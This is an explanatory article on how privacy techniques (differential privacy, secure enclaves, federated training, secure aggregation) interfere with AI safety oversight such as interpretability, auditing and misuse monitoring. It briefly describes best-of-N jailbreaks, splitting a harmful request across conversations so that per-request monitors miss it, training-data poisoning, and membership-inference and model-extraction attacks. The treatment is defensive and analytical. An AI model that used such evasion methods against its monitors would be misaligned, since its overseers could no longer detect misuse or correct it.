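# When privacy protections and safety oversight of AI systems work against each other

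## What privacy protections hide and what safety overseers need to see

Privacy protections for AI systems limit what anyone can learn about the people whose data trains a model or passes through it. Safety oversight means interpreting, auditing, evaluating and monitoring an AI system to find and stop harm, and nearly all of it depends on access to information. The two came into conflict in a commercial dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that from 9 June it would keep prompts to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days. The rule applied to business customers who until then had zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's commitment to keep nothing after it has processed a request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards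 with our customers* acknowledges that many customers in regulated industries found the rule difficult to work with. In August, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would continue to offer ZDR.

### Four kinds of oversight

"Oversight" covers four rather different jobs, and a protection that cripples one of them may leave another untouched.

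Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal workings. They need its weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the values the network computes as it turns an input into an output), and texts to run through it. A researcher who suspects that an internal unit responds to medical complaints will usually check by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, and real people may have written those passages.

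Auditors check a system against a standard, so they want to see the training data, the training process and the developer's own test results. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues add, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, that anyone who relies on an audit has to know that the model now in service is the one the auditor examined. The obstacle is what they call the edit problem, which is that whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. Audits for discrimination also need sensitive personal data, because, as Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, checking whether a model treats a group fairly usually means collecting each person's age, gender or race.

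Misuse monitoring depends on logs and identities. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. A filter that checks one variation at a time may find little wrong with it, but the attack is hard to miss when hundreds come from a single account. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) gives a less obvious example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy: somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Cross-request monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts, can connect the two only if it has both conversations and an identifier that links them.

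Evaluators need realistic inputs to test what a model can do and what it will do. A hospital that wants to know how well a network reads its scans has to try the network on its own patients' scans. Invented inputs are less informative, and they become less so the more real use differs from what the testers imagined. The most informative inputs are often the ones people have the best reason to keep private.

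### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) has an exact definition, which makes it the easiest protection to reason about. It applies to the output of a computation on a dataset, whether that output is a table of statistics or a trained model. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe it as a promise from the holder of data to the person the data describes: letting us use your data will not affect you, whatever other information is available. The formal version compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

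Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an outcome has a 1% probability without a certain person's data, adding that data can raise the probability to at most about 2.7%, because e is roughly 2.718. The inequality also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the probability cannot fall below about 0.37%. Smaller values of ε bring these limits closer together and require the procedure to add more noise.

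In practice the budgets are often much looser. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) gives ε values below 1 as typical for simple statistics and 10 as a common choice in deep learning. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, so the bound would allow an outcome's probability to rise from 1% to almost 100%. This is the worst case, and real attacks may achieve far less. The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for outright failure, and it needs to be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the dataset. Otherwise a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen person's whole record could qualify as differentially private.

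An old survey method shows what an overseer can still learn from data protected this way. A school asks students whether they have ever cheated in an exam, and each student tosses a coin in secret. Students who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A cheat then says "yes" with probability 75% and an honest student with probability 25%, a ratio of three, so the survey satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. The school can still estimate how common cheating is, since the share of "yes" answers is a quarter plus half the share of cheats, but it can't identify the cheats with any confidence. In the same way, an overseer can still estimate the rate of some behaviour, though less precisely, but can't reliably identify a particular culprit.

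No one can weaken the guarantee by processing the output without going back to the original data. This applies to auditors too, so they cannot recover what the noise removed, however ingenious their analysis. The guarantee is weaker for groups. With δ = 0, a procedure that protects one record at ε protects k records together only at kε. That is why a private study can still find that smoking causes cancer, to use Dwork and Roth's example, since that conclusion does not depend on whether any one smoker took part. Privacy losses also add up across analyses. Five analyses at ε = 0.1 total 0.5, so an inspector who keeps asking new questions will eventually use up the privacy budget.

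What privacy protections hide also depends on what counts as a record. Example-level privacy protects a single entry, such as one document. User-level privacy protects everything a person contributed, which would hinder a misuse investigator more, because investigators usually need to examine a user's conduct as a whole.

### Sealed hardware and proofs about hidden data

Differential privacy limits what a result gives away. Other tools keep the data itself out of sight while a computer works on it.

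A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its contents. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access from anything outside it, including the operating system. An administrator can switch the program off but sees only encrypted data. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, though security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such enclaves. The operator's safety staff are also locked out unless a safety check runs inside the enclave.

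Remote attestation lets a remote user find out which code an enclave is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The user verifies the signature and checks that the fingerprint matches the one they expect before sending any data. If the fingerprint also covers the model's weights, attestation solves the edit problem, because a user can confirm that the audited model is the one replying. Somebody still has to read the code to know whether it is any good, because a valid signature only identifies it.

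A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A customer who shows a driver's licence at a bar to prove their age also reveals their name and address. With a zero-knowledge proof, they could show that an officially signed document puts them over the legal age without revealing even their date of birth. Similarly, an AI company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's weights, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later prove that a given answer came from those weights. For large models, producing such a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. The proof also establishes only one statement, chosen beforehand, so it is little help to an overseer who does not yet know what to look for.

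### Where the conflicts come from

Some conflicts are inherent in the privacy protection itself. An investigator who asks whether a particular document gave a model a dangerous habit is asking about the very influence that example-level differential privacy limits. Better engineering cannot remove this conflict while the guarantee remains strong. Either the investigator has to ask a different question, or someone has to decide to protect that document less.

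Other conflicts arise because privacy methods add noise or require a lot of computation or communication. Statistics with noise added for privacy may be too inaccurate to use for a small group but accurate enough for a large one. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stays encrypted, requires heavy computation even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs, needs less computation but many more messages. These conflicts shrink as methods improve. Dwork and Roth emphasize that differential privacy is a definition, not a particular algorithm, and that some algorithms that satisfy it at a given ε are much more accurate than others.

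In other cases, a law or contract decides who may see the data, and the technology hardly matters. Anthropic's customers told the company that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, so their own employees must review any suspicious conversations. OpenAI, by contrast, has a legal duty to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that its systems flag as possible cases and has people review them, even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). In *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026), Mengyi Xu, a lawyer at Anthropic, counts the tension between safety and privacy among the "hardest questions that we have to grapple with on a daily basis".

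Disputes over who holds data are easily mistaken for cases where privacy and oversight are incompatible by definition. The dispute over 30-day retention at first seemed to be such a case, because requests cannot be compared once they are deleted. But someone other than the AI provider can hold the requests for comparison, and both companies have since built systems that rely on this.

### Privacy against whom

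Privacy protections also differ in whom they protect people from. In the central form of differential privacy, a curator holds the raw data and adds noise to whatever is released. NIST, the US standards agency, places the privacy barrier between this curator and the analyst, and notes that many curators are not considered trustworthy. In the local form, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the curator sees only noisy data, but the results are much less accurate. Both forms use the same inequality, but the central form protects people from the public that reads the results and leaves the access of the curator's own safety team unchanged, while the local form protects them from the curator, including its safety team.

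Keeping data private from the state is a different goal from keeping it private from the provider. A court cannot order a provider to hand over logs it has deleted. If the logs are stored in the customer's own cloud account, the provider's staff cannot read them, but a court can still seek them from the customer. A design that protects data from the provider can therefore do little for someone worried about the government. Governments also act as safety overseers, which complicates matters further.

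*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) examines a deal in which Google and Mastercard used secure multi-party computation to combine their data on users, justified by the argument that the data fell outside privacy law. In the paper's general example of such matching, one company knows that a person saw an advertisement, the other knows that the person bought the product, and the combined record can train a model. Yew and colleagues assume that the cryptography worked, but object that the law treats data as harmless once outsiders cannot read it, even though the firms running the computation learn more than before. Safety monitoring raises the same suspicion because it also gives a company a reason to watch its users closely.

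### Structured transparency

If the useful question is who sees what, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a better framing than a choice between more privacy and more access. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with the knowledge. The idea is much older than the name. A secret ballot publishes the count and hides each vote, and a bomb-sniffing dog signals whether a suitcase contains explosives without revealing what else is inside.

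Three obstacles usually stand in the way. Nothing technical stops someone who has a copy of a piece of information from misusing it (the copy problem). The needed fact tends to come with facts nobody needs, as on a driver's licence (the bundling problem). Appointing a trusted inspector to deal with both problems creates a new party who knows more than anyone else and must also be watched, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

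Their remedy has five parts. To tell them apart, suppose an outside laboratory tests a company's medical model on a hospital's records.

- Input privacy: neither the laboratory nor the company can read the records while the test runs.
- Output privacy: nobody can work back from the published score to a patient.
- Input verification: the laboratory can confirm that the records really came from the hospital.
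- Output verification: everyone can confirm that the score came from the agreed test on the agreed model.
- Flow governance: no party can change these rules alone.

Enclaves serve the first of these aims and differential privacy the second, while attestation and zero-knowledge proofs do most of the verifying.

Commercial systems have begun to do the kind of unbundling Trask and colleagues describe. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes software that scans conversations in the customer's own storage and, when it detects a threat, writes a report for the customer's security team that contains neither prompts nor responses. But such a scan finds what its designers built it to find, whereas a person reading raw logs sometimes notices something nobody had thought to look for, and it is hard to see how targeted tests could replace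 that. Trask and colleagues also warn that because the tools enforce whatever rules their owners choose, a company could use flawless encryption to learn how best to manipulate its users.

### Where privacy and safety agree

Privacy and safety oversight often call for the same measure. A model that has memorised its training records may repeat them to anyone who finds the right prompt, which is both a privacy breach and a failure that safety testers look for, so reducing memorisation serves both goals. The standard test for such leakage is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. Cresswell reports that strong differential privacy has proved an effective defence against it. Monitoring can also protect privacy. Some of the misuse that Anthropic describes involved credentials stolen from business customers, and their use is difficult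 to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

This agreement does not always hold, though. Adversarial training, which hardens a model by showing it deliberately misleading inputs, can weaken privacy. Cresswell cites an experiment by Song and colleagues on six common defences of this general type. All six made membership inference more successful than it was against the same model with no defence. One likely cause is that adversarial training can increase the influence of individual data points on the model, an influence that differential privacy limits.

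## Differentially private training and the explanation of models

Developers who want to limit how much individual examples influence a neural network usually train it with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. DP-SGD changes how the network learns, so it can also change what an overseer finds when trying to explain the network later. Researchers have tested this mostly on image classifiers, and their results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

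### How DP-SGD works

A network learns in many small steps. At each step, ordinary training takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD breaks this step into four operations, which Harder, Bauer and Park (2019) set out in *Interpretable and Differentially Private Predictions*:

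1. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each of the L examples in the batch.
2. Measure the length ‖gᵢ‖ of each gradient, and shrink any that is longer than a fixed limit C until its length is C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by L and move the weights w against the result, by a step of size η.

In one line:

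w ← w − η · (1/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ]

A calculation called a privacy accountant then combines the privacy loss from all the steps into a single ε and δ. The total depends on the amount of noise, the number of steps and the share of the dataset in each randomly drawn batch.

Suppose a batch has 100 examples and C = 1. Ninety-nine of the gradients have length 0.5 and point east. The last one comes from an unusual medical record, has length 50 and points north. Without clipping, the average gradient is 0.495 east and 0.5 north, so one record affects the model about as much as the other 99 together. Clipping cuts the unusual gradient to length 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which makes the average 0.495 east and 0.01 north. With σ = 1.3, a value that Harder and colleagues used, the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of 0.013. The eastward part of the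 average is 38 times as large as that, while the northward part, which comes from the unusual record, is smaller than the noise.

The noise is added across all the weights, so its total length grows with the square root of their number, while each clipped gradient has a length of at most C. Larger networks are usually more accurate without privacy, but with it they tend to lose more accuracy unless the developer also uses much larger batches. Harder and colleagues trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, at ε = 1.19. The one with 26,010 weights reached 81% accuracy, and the one with 431,080 weights reached only 75%. At equal settings, the noise in the larger network is about four times as long.

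### What happens to the heat maps

Most of the experiments use attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's decision. For an image, the scores form a heat map.

*When Differential Privacy Meets Interpretability* (Naidu, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2021) tests Grad-CAM heat maps on VGG-16, a standard image network trained to tell cats from dogs. The team multiplied each picture by its heat map, so that mainly the highlighted regions remained, and ran the masked picture through the network. If the map highlights the right regions, the network's confidence should hardly drop. The average drop was 2% without differential privacy, 6% at ε = 10 and 13% at ε = 0.5. Masking can also raise confidence by removing distractions. It did so for 95% of pictures without privacy and 68% at ε = 0.5, although the lowest share, 63%, came at the looser ε = 1.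 On APTOS, a set of retina photographs for grading diabetic eye disease, accuracy on masked images rose by nearly 15% between ε = 10 and no privacy, so even a loose privacy budget made a noticeable difference.

Harder and colleagues judged their heat maps by eye. At ε = 2 and ε = 5.4 they could hardly see any connection between the map and the picture. Judging by eye gives weaker evidence, since a map can look tidy and still misrepresent the network.

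*The privacy-explainability trade-off* (Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) is the largest benchmark. The researchers trained 128 models across seven architectures and eleven datasets of images and sensor readings, and applied nine attribution methods. Most of the private models had an ε of about 5. Differential privacy made the attribution maps more jagged in almost every setting. It also made them less faithful by most measures. When the researchers blotted out regions in order of their supposed importance, the private models' predictions usually followed the expected pattern less closely. The SCDB dataset consists of artificial images in which certain shapes determine the right answer, so the researchers knew which regions a good map should highlight. The private models' maps overlapped less with those shapes and spread into irrelevant parts of the image.

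There were exceptions. On one test, which checks whether a tiny change to the input leaves the map roughly the same, private versions of the ConvNeXt architecture did best on every kind of image except medical ones. Occlusion is an attribution method that covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes. Private training roughened its maps less than those of gradient-based methods. Saifullah and colleagues think this is because random noise largely cancels out within a patch. They also warn that a smooth map is worthless if it is wrong, and private training often changed the occlusion maps a lot.

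Differentially private training also harms other kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations describe what would have to change for a decision to come out differently ("with €5,000 more income, you would have got the loan"). *SoK* (2023), a survey of how fairness, interpretability and privacy interact, reports that the changes these explanations propose grow larger as privacy tightens. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) reports harm even to decision trees, which people choose partly because they are easy to read.

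### Noise or lower accuracy?

A less accurate model may have worse explanations because it has learned less to explain. The cats-and-dogs experiment has this problem, since the heat maps visibly improved between ε = 1 and ε = 5, where accuracy also jumped by almost 25%. In the benchmark by Saifullah and colleagues, private training lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 87% to 59% on everyday photographs and from 86% to 71% on skin lesions. They tried to tune the private models to match the ordinary ones and list the remaining gap among their limitations.

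In *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020) trained networks to recognise facial expressions and looked at one face that every network wrongly classified as happy. For the most private network, with ε = 0.5 and an accuracy of 51%, the important pixels were scattered at random. For networks with looser privacy budgets, they clustered around the lips. The scattered pixels may have been an accurate explanation rather than one damaged by privacy. Patel and colleagues conclude that the most private network was classifying the face more or less at random, so a faithful explanation of its output would also look random.

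Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, come closest to separating the two causes. They trained three kinds of network on about 6,000 chest X-rays showing tuberculosis, pneumonia or neither, at six privacy budgets from ε = 0.4 to 10. The ordinary networks were about 96% accurate, and by their account nearly all the private ones matched them, except on healthy chests at small ε. They then compared heat maps for images on which a private and an ordinary network gave the same diagnosis. The average rank correlation never exceeded 0.32, where 1 would mean that both maps ranked the pixels' importance identically. With two of the five attribution methods, the maps disagreed on whether a pixel counted for or against the diagnosis for more than 45% of pixels, close to the 50% expected by chance.

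One of the paper's figures doesn't fit, though. The private and ordinary networks agreed on more than half of the images in only about 70% of the settings, but two networks that are each right on 95% of images must agree on at least 90% of them. Either the agreement score is not a plain percentage, or the accuracies were not as close as the paper claims, which would weaken the result considerably.

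Even if the accuracies were close, a low correlation shows only that the private network works differently. Manna and Sett found that the two networks' early layers were nearly alike and the later ones much less so. Gradient-based heat maps depend on how sensitive the output is to small changes in each layer, and in almost every layer Manna and Sett detected no statistical relationship between the two networks' sensitivities. But Saifullah and colleagues point out that networks with identical accuracy can rely on entirely different cues. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starting points might also have quite different heat maps, and one would want to know how different before attributing the differences to private training.

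Whether the difference in explanations is a problem depends on what the auditor is doing. If the private model is the one in service, the auditor needs explanations that are faithful to it, whether or not they resemble those of a non-private model. But a company with confidential training records might prefer to deploy the ordinary model and give the auditor a version trained with differential privacy. The low correlations are a strong argument against that arrangement, because the auditor would be explaining the wrong model. The noise probably does some damage to explanations beyond what the loss of accuracy causes, but none of these experiments measures how much.

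Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a model simple enough to read directly. Harder and colleagues built a classifier from a few linear formulas per class, in which the size of a coefficient shows how much a feature counts. On 100,140 hospital records with 62 features each, it reached 82.8% accuracy without privacy and 82.0% at ε of about 1.5, against 84% for an ordinary neural network. The formulas became hard to read only under very strong privacy (ε below 0.1), which spread the weight over many features. The method works well for tables of test results, but it can't be used to build a chatbot.

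### Tracing behaviour to training examples

A heat map explains a decision by showing which parts of the input influenced it. An investigator who has found a dangerous behavior in a model may instead want to know which training documents caused it. The most direct test is to train the model with and without a given document and compare the results, but differential privacy, by definition, limits how much a single document can affect the trained model.

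Rust and Søgaard (2023), in *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, turn this into a theorem. Let p be the probability of some output after training on the full dataset, p₁ the probability after leaving out the most influential example, and p₂ the probability after leaving out any other example. They call a model easy to trace if leaving out the first matters much more than leaving out the second:

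p − p₁ > e^a · (p − p₂)

Here a measures how far the most influential example stands out. Differential privacy, with δ = 0, requires p ≤ e^ε · p₁. Rearranging the first inequality, dividing by p₁ and combining it with the second gives

e^ε > 1 + e^a · (p − p₂) / p₁

So, other things being equal, an example can stand out further only if ε is larger.

Differential privacy limits the absolute size of any one example's effect. The top example can still stand out from the rest at a small ε if the others have almost no effect, because p − p₂ is then close to zero. But at ε = 0.1, one example can raise the probability of an output from 10% to at most about 11%, and an investigator would need to retrain the model many times to distinguish that difference from the randomness of training. The looser privacy budgets common in deep learning hardly restrict the effect, so the conflict matters only when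 the privacy guarantee is strong.

Rust and Søgaard got less clear-cut results from their experiments than from their theorem. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a language model that covers 100 languages, on sentences that each existed in seven languages, both without privacy and with privacy budgets from ε = 1 to 30. They then estimated whether influence was concentrated in a few versions of a sentence, which makes tracing easier, or spread evenly over all of them. Influence was spread evenly in the most private models, as the theorem would suggest, but also in the models without privacy, which represented a sentence and its translations in much the same way. Influence was easiest to trace at intermediate budgets. Evidently, privacy is not the only thing that makes a model hard to trace.

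Private training hinders outside auditors more than the developer's own staff. A developer who holds the training data and saved copies of the model can compute influence scores for a private model, as Rust and Søgaard did. But the developer can't publish the scores under the same privacy guarantee, because computing them requires the raw data.

This loss is less serious than it sounds, because the bound that makes a document untraceable also limits the harm it can do. Suppose an attacker adds a poisoned document to the training data to plant a harmful response that would otherwise occur one time in a million. At ε = 2, and ignoring δ, one poisoned record can raise this to at most about seven in a million, so there is little need to find that record. The protection weakens quickly as the attacker adds more. Ten records are protected only at ε = 20, which allows the response's probability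 to rise by a factor of almost 500 million, so differential privacy gives no meaningful guarantee against a few dozen.

An investigator can still trace influence to groups of records. A developer can leave out a whole website or topic, retrain the model and see whether a habit disappears. The privacy guarantee covers single records, so it does little to hide the result. Rust and Søgaard give the example of a social security number that appears in the training data in several languages. An attacker might still extract the number but couldn't tell which language it came from. Explanations that don't refer to the training data also remain possible. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (2025) mentions explanations based on input features and on circuits, which are groups of internal units that together carry out part of a computation.

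### Small groups and rare cases

DP-SGD mainly preserves what many examples have in common. In the numerical example, the shared eastward pull survived, but the northward one was lost in the noise. If the unusual record belonged to a patient with a rare disease, the model would have learned next to nothing about that disease. Rare examples often have long gradients because the model is still getting them wrong, so clipping shortens them most. The noise also hides small groups more, because it is just as large for a group of twenty as for a group of twenty thousand.

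*Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, found that differential privacy affects a model's accuracy unequally across groups. Several later papers cited by Rust and Søgaard also found that privacy and fairness conflict. Rust and Søgaard's own theoretical work describes an exception. If every training sentence exists in many languages and the model represents all the translations identically, no single sentence is rare and the model can treat all the languages equally well. They acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold in practice.

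Average accuracy can hide the problem. The Wafer dataset in the benchmark by Saifullah and colleagues contains sensor readings from computer chip manufacturing, and most of the wafers are normal. Without differential privacy, two quite different networks were about 99% accurate. With it, at ε = 5, both scored exactly 89.21%. The most likely explanation is that both had learned to label every wafer normal, which would make them useless for detecting faults despite their 89% accuracy.

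The same could happen with behaviour that matters for safety. If a developer used DP-SGD for safety training and only a handful of examples showed how to respond to a rare, dangerous request, the model might not learn the right response. It would be equally slow to learn bad behaviour from a handful of bad examples, which is a benefit, but the algorithm cannot distinguish the two cases. Evaluators of private models should therefore report results for rare categories separately and test those categories more heavily than their frequency would suggest.

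### Language models

Google researchers have used DP-SGD for all of a language model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which has one billion weights and was trained with ε ≤ 2. To keep the noise manageable, the researchers used batches of about 518,000 text sequences for 100,000 steps. The table compares the model with a recent non-private model of the same size and with GPT-2, released in 2019.

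| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is proportionally widest on TriviaQA. This is to be expected if differentially private training mainly reduces a model's knowledge of facts that few documents mention, though the two models also differ in their training recipes.

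In return, the model seems not to memorise its training data. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no memorisation, even when they counted continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. Every non-private Gemma model had memorised a detectable amount. This is a clear gain, although a weaker model might have memorised somewhat less anyway.

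The guarantee of ε ≤ 2 covers only one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a long document fills several. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counting as a separate record. For a short document that appeared seven times, the guarantee weakens to about ε = 14, which lets the document change the probability of a training outcome by a factor of more than a million. A poisoned or private text copied across the web could therefore have much more influence than ε ≤ 2 would allow.

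Sinha and colleagues released VaultGemma's weights, so interpretability researchers can study it like any other open model. Further processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee, so a private model is also easier to share with outside auditors. It is less clear how well the usual interpretability tools work on such models, because the experiments on heat maps used much smaller networks and mostly images. Some of the closest evidence concerns concept vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to a human idea such as "irregular border". Manna and Sett cite work by Lucieri and colleagues on biomedical data in which differential privacy made these vectors less accurate and more variable. Researchers look for similar directions in language models and may have the same problem there.

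The evidence is better on what private language models get wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, on some 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They chose GPT-J because its original training data is public and ends in 2020, so they could test it on articles that could not have been in that data. The model wrote an article from a title, and an automatic checker compared each claim in the result with the real article. On articles about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing about these subjects. On science articles the drop was smaller, from 56.1% to 53.5%.

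These differences are modest, and the one at ε = 16 on the AI articles was not statistically significant. But human readers found a larger gap than the automatic checker did. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. The readers were five graduate students who looked at articles on 30 topics, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

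When the private model had failed to learn something, it filled the gap with false statements, often the same ones each time. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the model spreading probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. They also varied how often a fact appeared in the training data. A private model needed several repetitions to learn a fact, and under stricter privacy budgets it did not learn the fact even at the highest frequencies they tried. If a warning about a drug interaction appeared in only two of a hospital's letters, a model privately fine-tuned on those letters would probably miss the warning and write something fluent in its place.

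A developer who relies on perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's quality, could easily overlook this. Perplexity is lower the better a model predicts text, and on the science articles the private models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong. Fine-tuning did not noticeably damage what GPT-J already knew, so a developer with public data on the important facts can teach the model those first, without privacy protections, and use DP-SGD only for the confidential records.

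### Explanations that reveal the training data

Explanations can in turn leak private data. Membership inference attacks usually rely on the model's answers, and an explanation gives the attacker more information. *Translating theory into practice* (Lucieri, Dengel and Ahmed, 2023) reviews these attacks. In some cases, attackers needed only to measure how much the importance scores varied across an input's features. This probably works because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, so small changes to those examples affect the output less. Explanations can also help attackers copy the model itself. In experiments on small images, gradient-based explanations cut the number of queries this required by a factor of 1,000.

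Explanation methods that compute gradients inside the network leaked more information than methods that perturb the input and measure how the output changes. Differential privacy also roughened the maps from perturbation methods less, so a developer who needs both privacy and explanations has two reasons to start with these methods.

Training the model with DP-SGD protects the training data against such attacks, more strongly the smaller ε is, because an explanation computed from a private model inherits the model's guarantee. But some methods need further data. To explain a decision about one loan applicant, they fit a simple formula to the model's decisions on similar applicants, who deserve privacy too. Patel and colleagues fit the formula by the same technique as DP-SGD, adding noise at each step. On film reviews at ε = 0.1, the five most influential words in their private explanations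 included, on average, 3.9 of the five picked out by LIME, a popular non-private method.

Every new explanation uses up some of the privacy budget. Patel and colleagues use less of it by reusing earlier answers. If someone has already asked about a very similar case, the system returns the old explanation without using any budget, and otherwise it starts its calculation from the most suitable earlier one. In their tests, roughly the first 100 of 1,500 questions used most of the budget. When the budget runs out, the system can still assemble explanations from old ones, but with larger errors. Tighter privacy also makes explanations less accurate. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 per explanation multiplied the error by about six for film reviews and by more than twenty for census records. Because the noise is random, a fresh calculation for the same applicant could also give a somewhat different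 explanation, which is awkward if the applicant wants to contest the decision.

When Patel and colleagues combined both protections, they had to use even more of the privacy budget to get explanations of the same quality. A model trained with strong differential privacy behaves erratically around many inputs, so a simple formula fits it badly.

Manna and Sett gave up on private training for this reason. Their proposed system for chest X-rays uses an ordinary model and shows the doctor only the diagnosis and a heat map, which the software blurs into blocks of 14 by 14 pixels and adds noise to. The doctors they consulted found the maps useful at ε = 4 and above. However, the noise is only enough to hide differences of up to 16 pixels between two maps. Removing one patient from the training data could change the entire map, so this ε doesn't bound what the map reveals about the patients in that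 data.

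## Federated training and the inspection of contributions

DP-SGD limits what a model reveals about its training data, but someone still has to collect that data. Federated training avoids this by keeping the data on people's phones or a hospital's own computers and sending only changes to the model to the developer's server. The developer can't inspect the data, and a common addition called secure aggregation also hides each participant's changes. This makes it harder to detect tampering with the model or widespread mistakes in the data.

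### A round of federated training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method for data that is too private or too bulky to upload. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model a little further on its own data.
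3. Each client works out how its weights have changed and sends the changes, its update, to the server.
4. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the average to the shared model.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of WeBank, a Chinese bank, as applications of federated training. It distinguishes systems that run on thousands to billions of phones from those that join up to a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, a difference that matters a great deal for security.

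An update can reveal private data. A keyboard model typically has at least one weight for each word in its vocabulary, and that weight changes only if the person typed the word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that anyone who reads a single update can therefore list the words its sender has recently typed. But the server only needs the sum of the updates.

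### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol developed for phones, in which each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own, so the masks cancel when the server adds everything up. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock.

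Suppose three clients have updates of 2, 3 and 40, and numbers wrap round at 100. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 71, clients 1 and 3 share 38, and clients 2 and 3 share 64. The lower-numbered client in each pair adds the mask.

- Client 1 sends 2 + 71 + 38 = 111, which wraps round to 11.
- Client 2 sends 3 − 71 + 64 = −4, which wraps round to 96.
- Client 3 sends 40 − 38 − 64 = −62, which wraps round to 38.

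The server adds 11, 96 and 38 to get 145, which wraps round to 45, the correct sum of the three updates. It cannot detect that one update was far larger than the others, because three updates of 15, with masks of 71, 25 and 52, would have produced the same messages.

A real update has one number per weight, so the clients generate long masks from short shared secrets. Phones also lose their connection mid-round, so some masks don't cancel. Each client therefore splits its secret into pieces and gives one to every other client. If a client drops out, enough of the others can combine their pieces to reconstruct its masks. A dishonest server could exploit this by pretending that a client had dropped out, so each client adds a second mask of its own, and honest clients never hand over the pieces for both of a client's masks.

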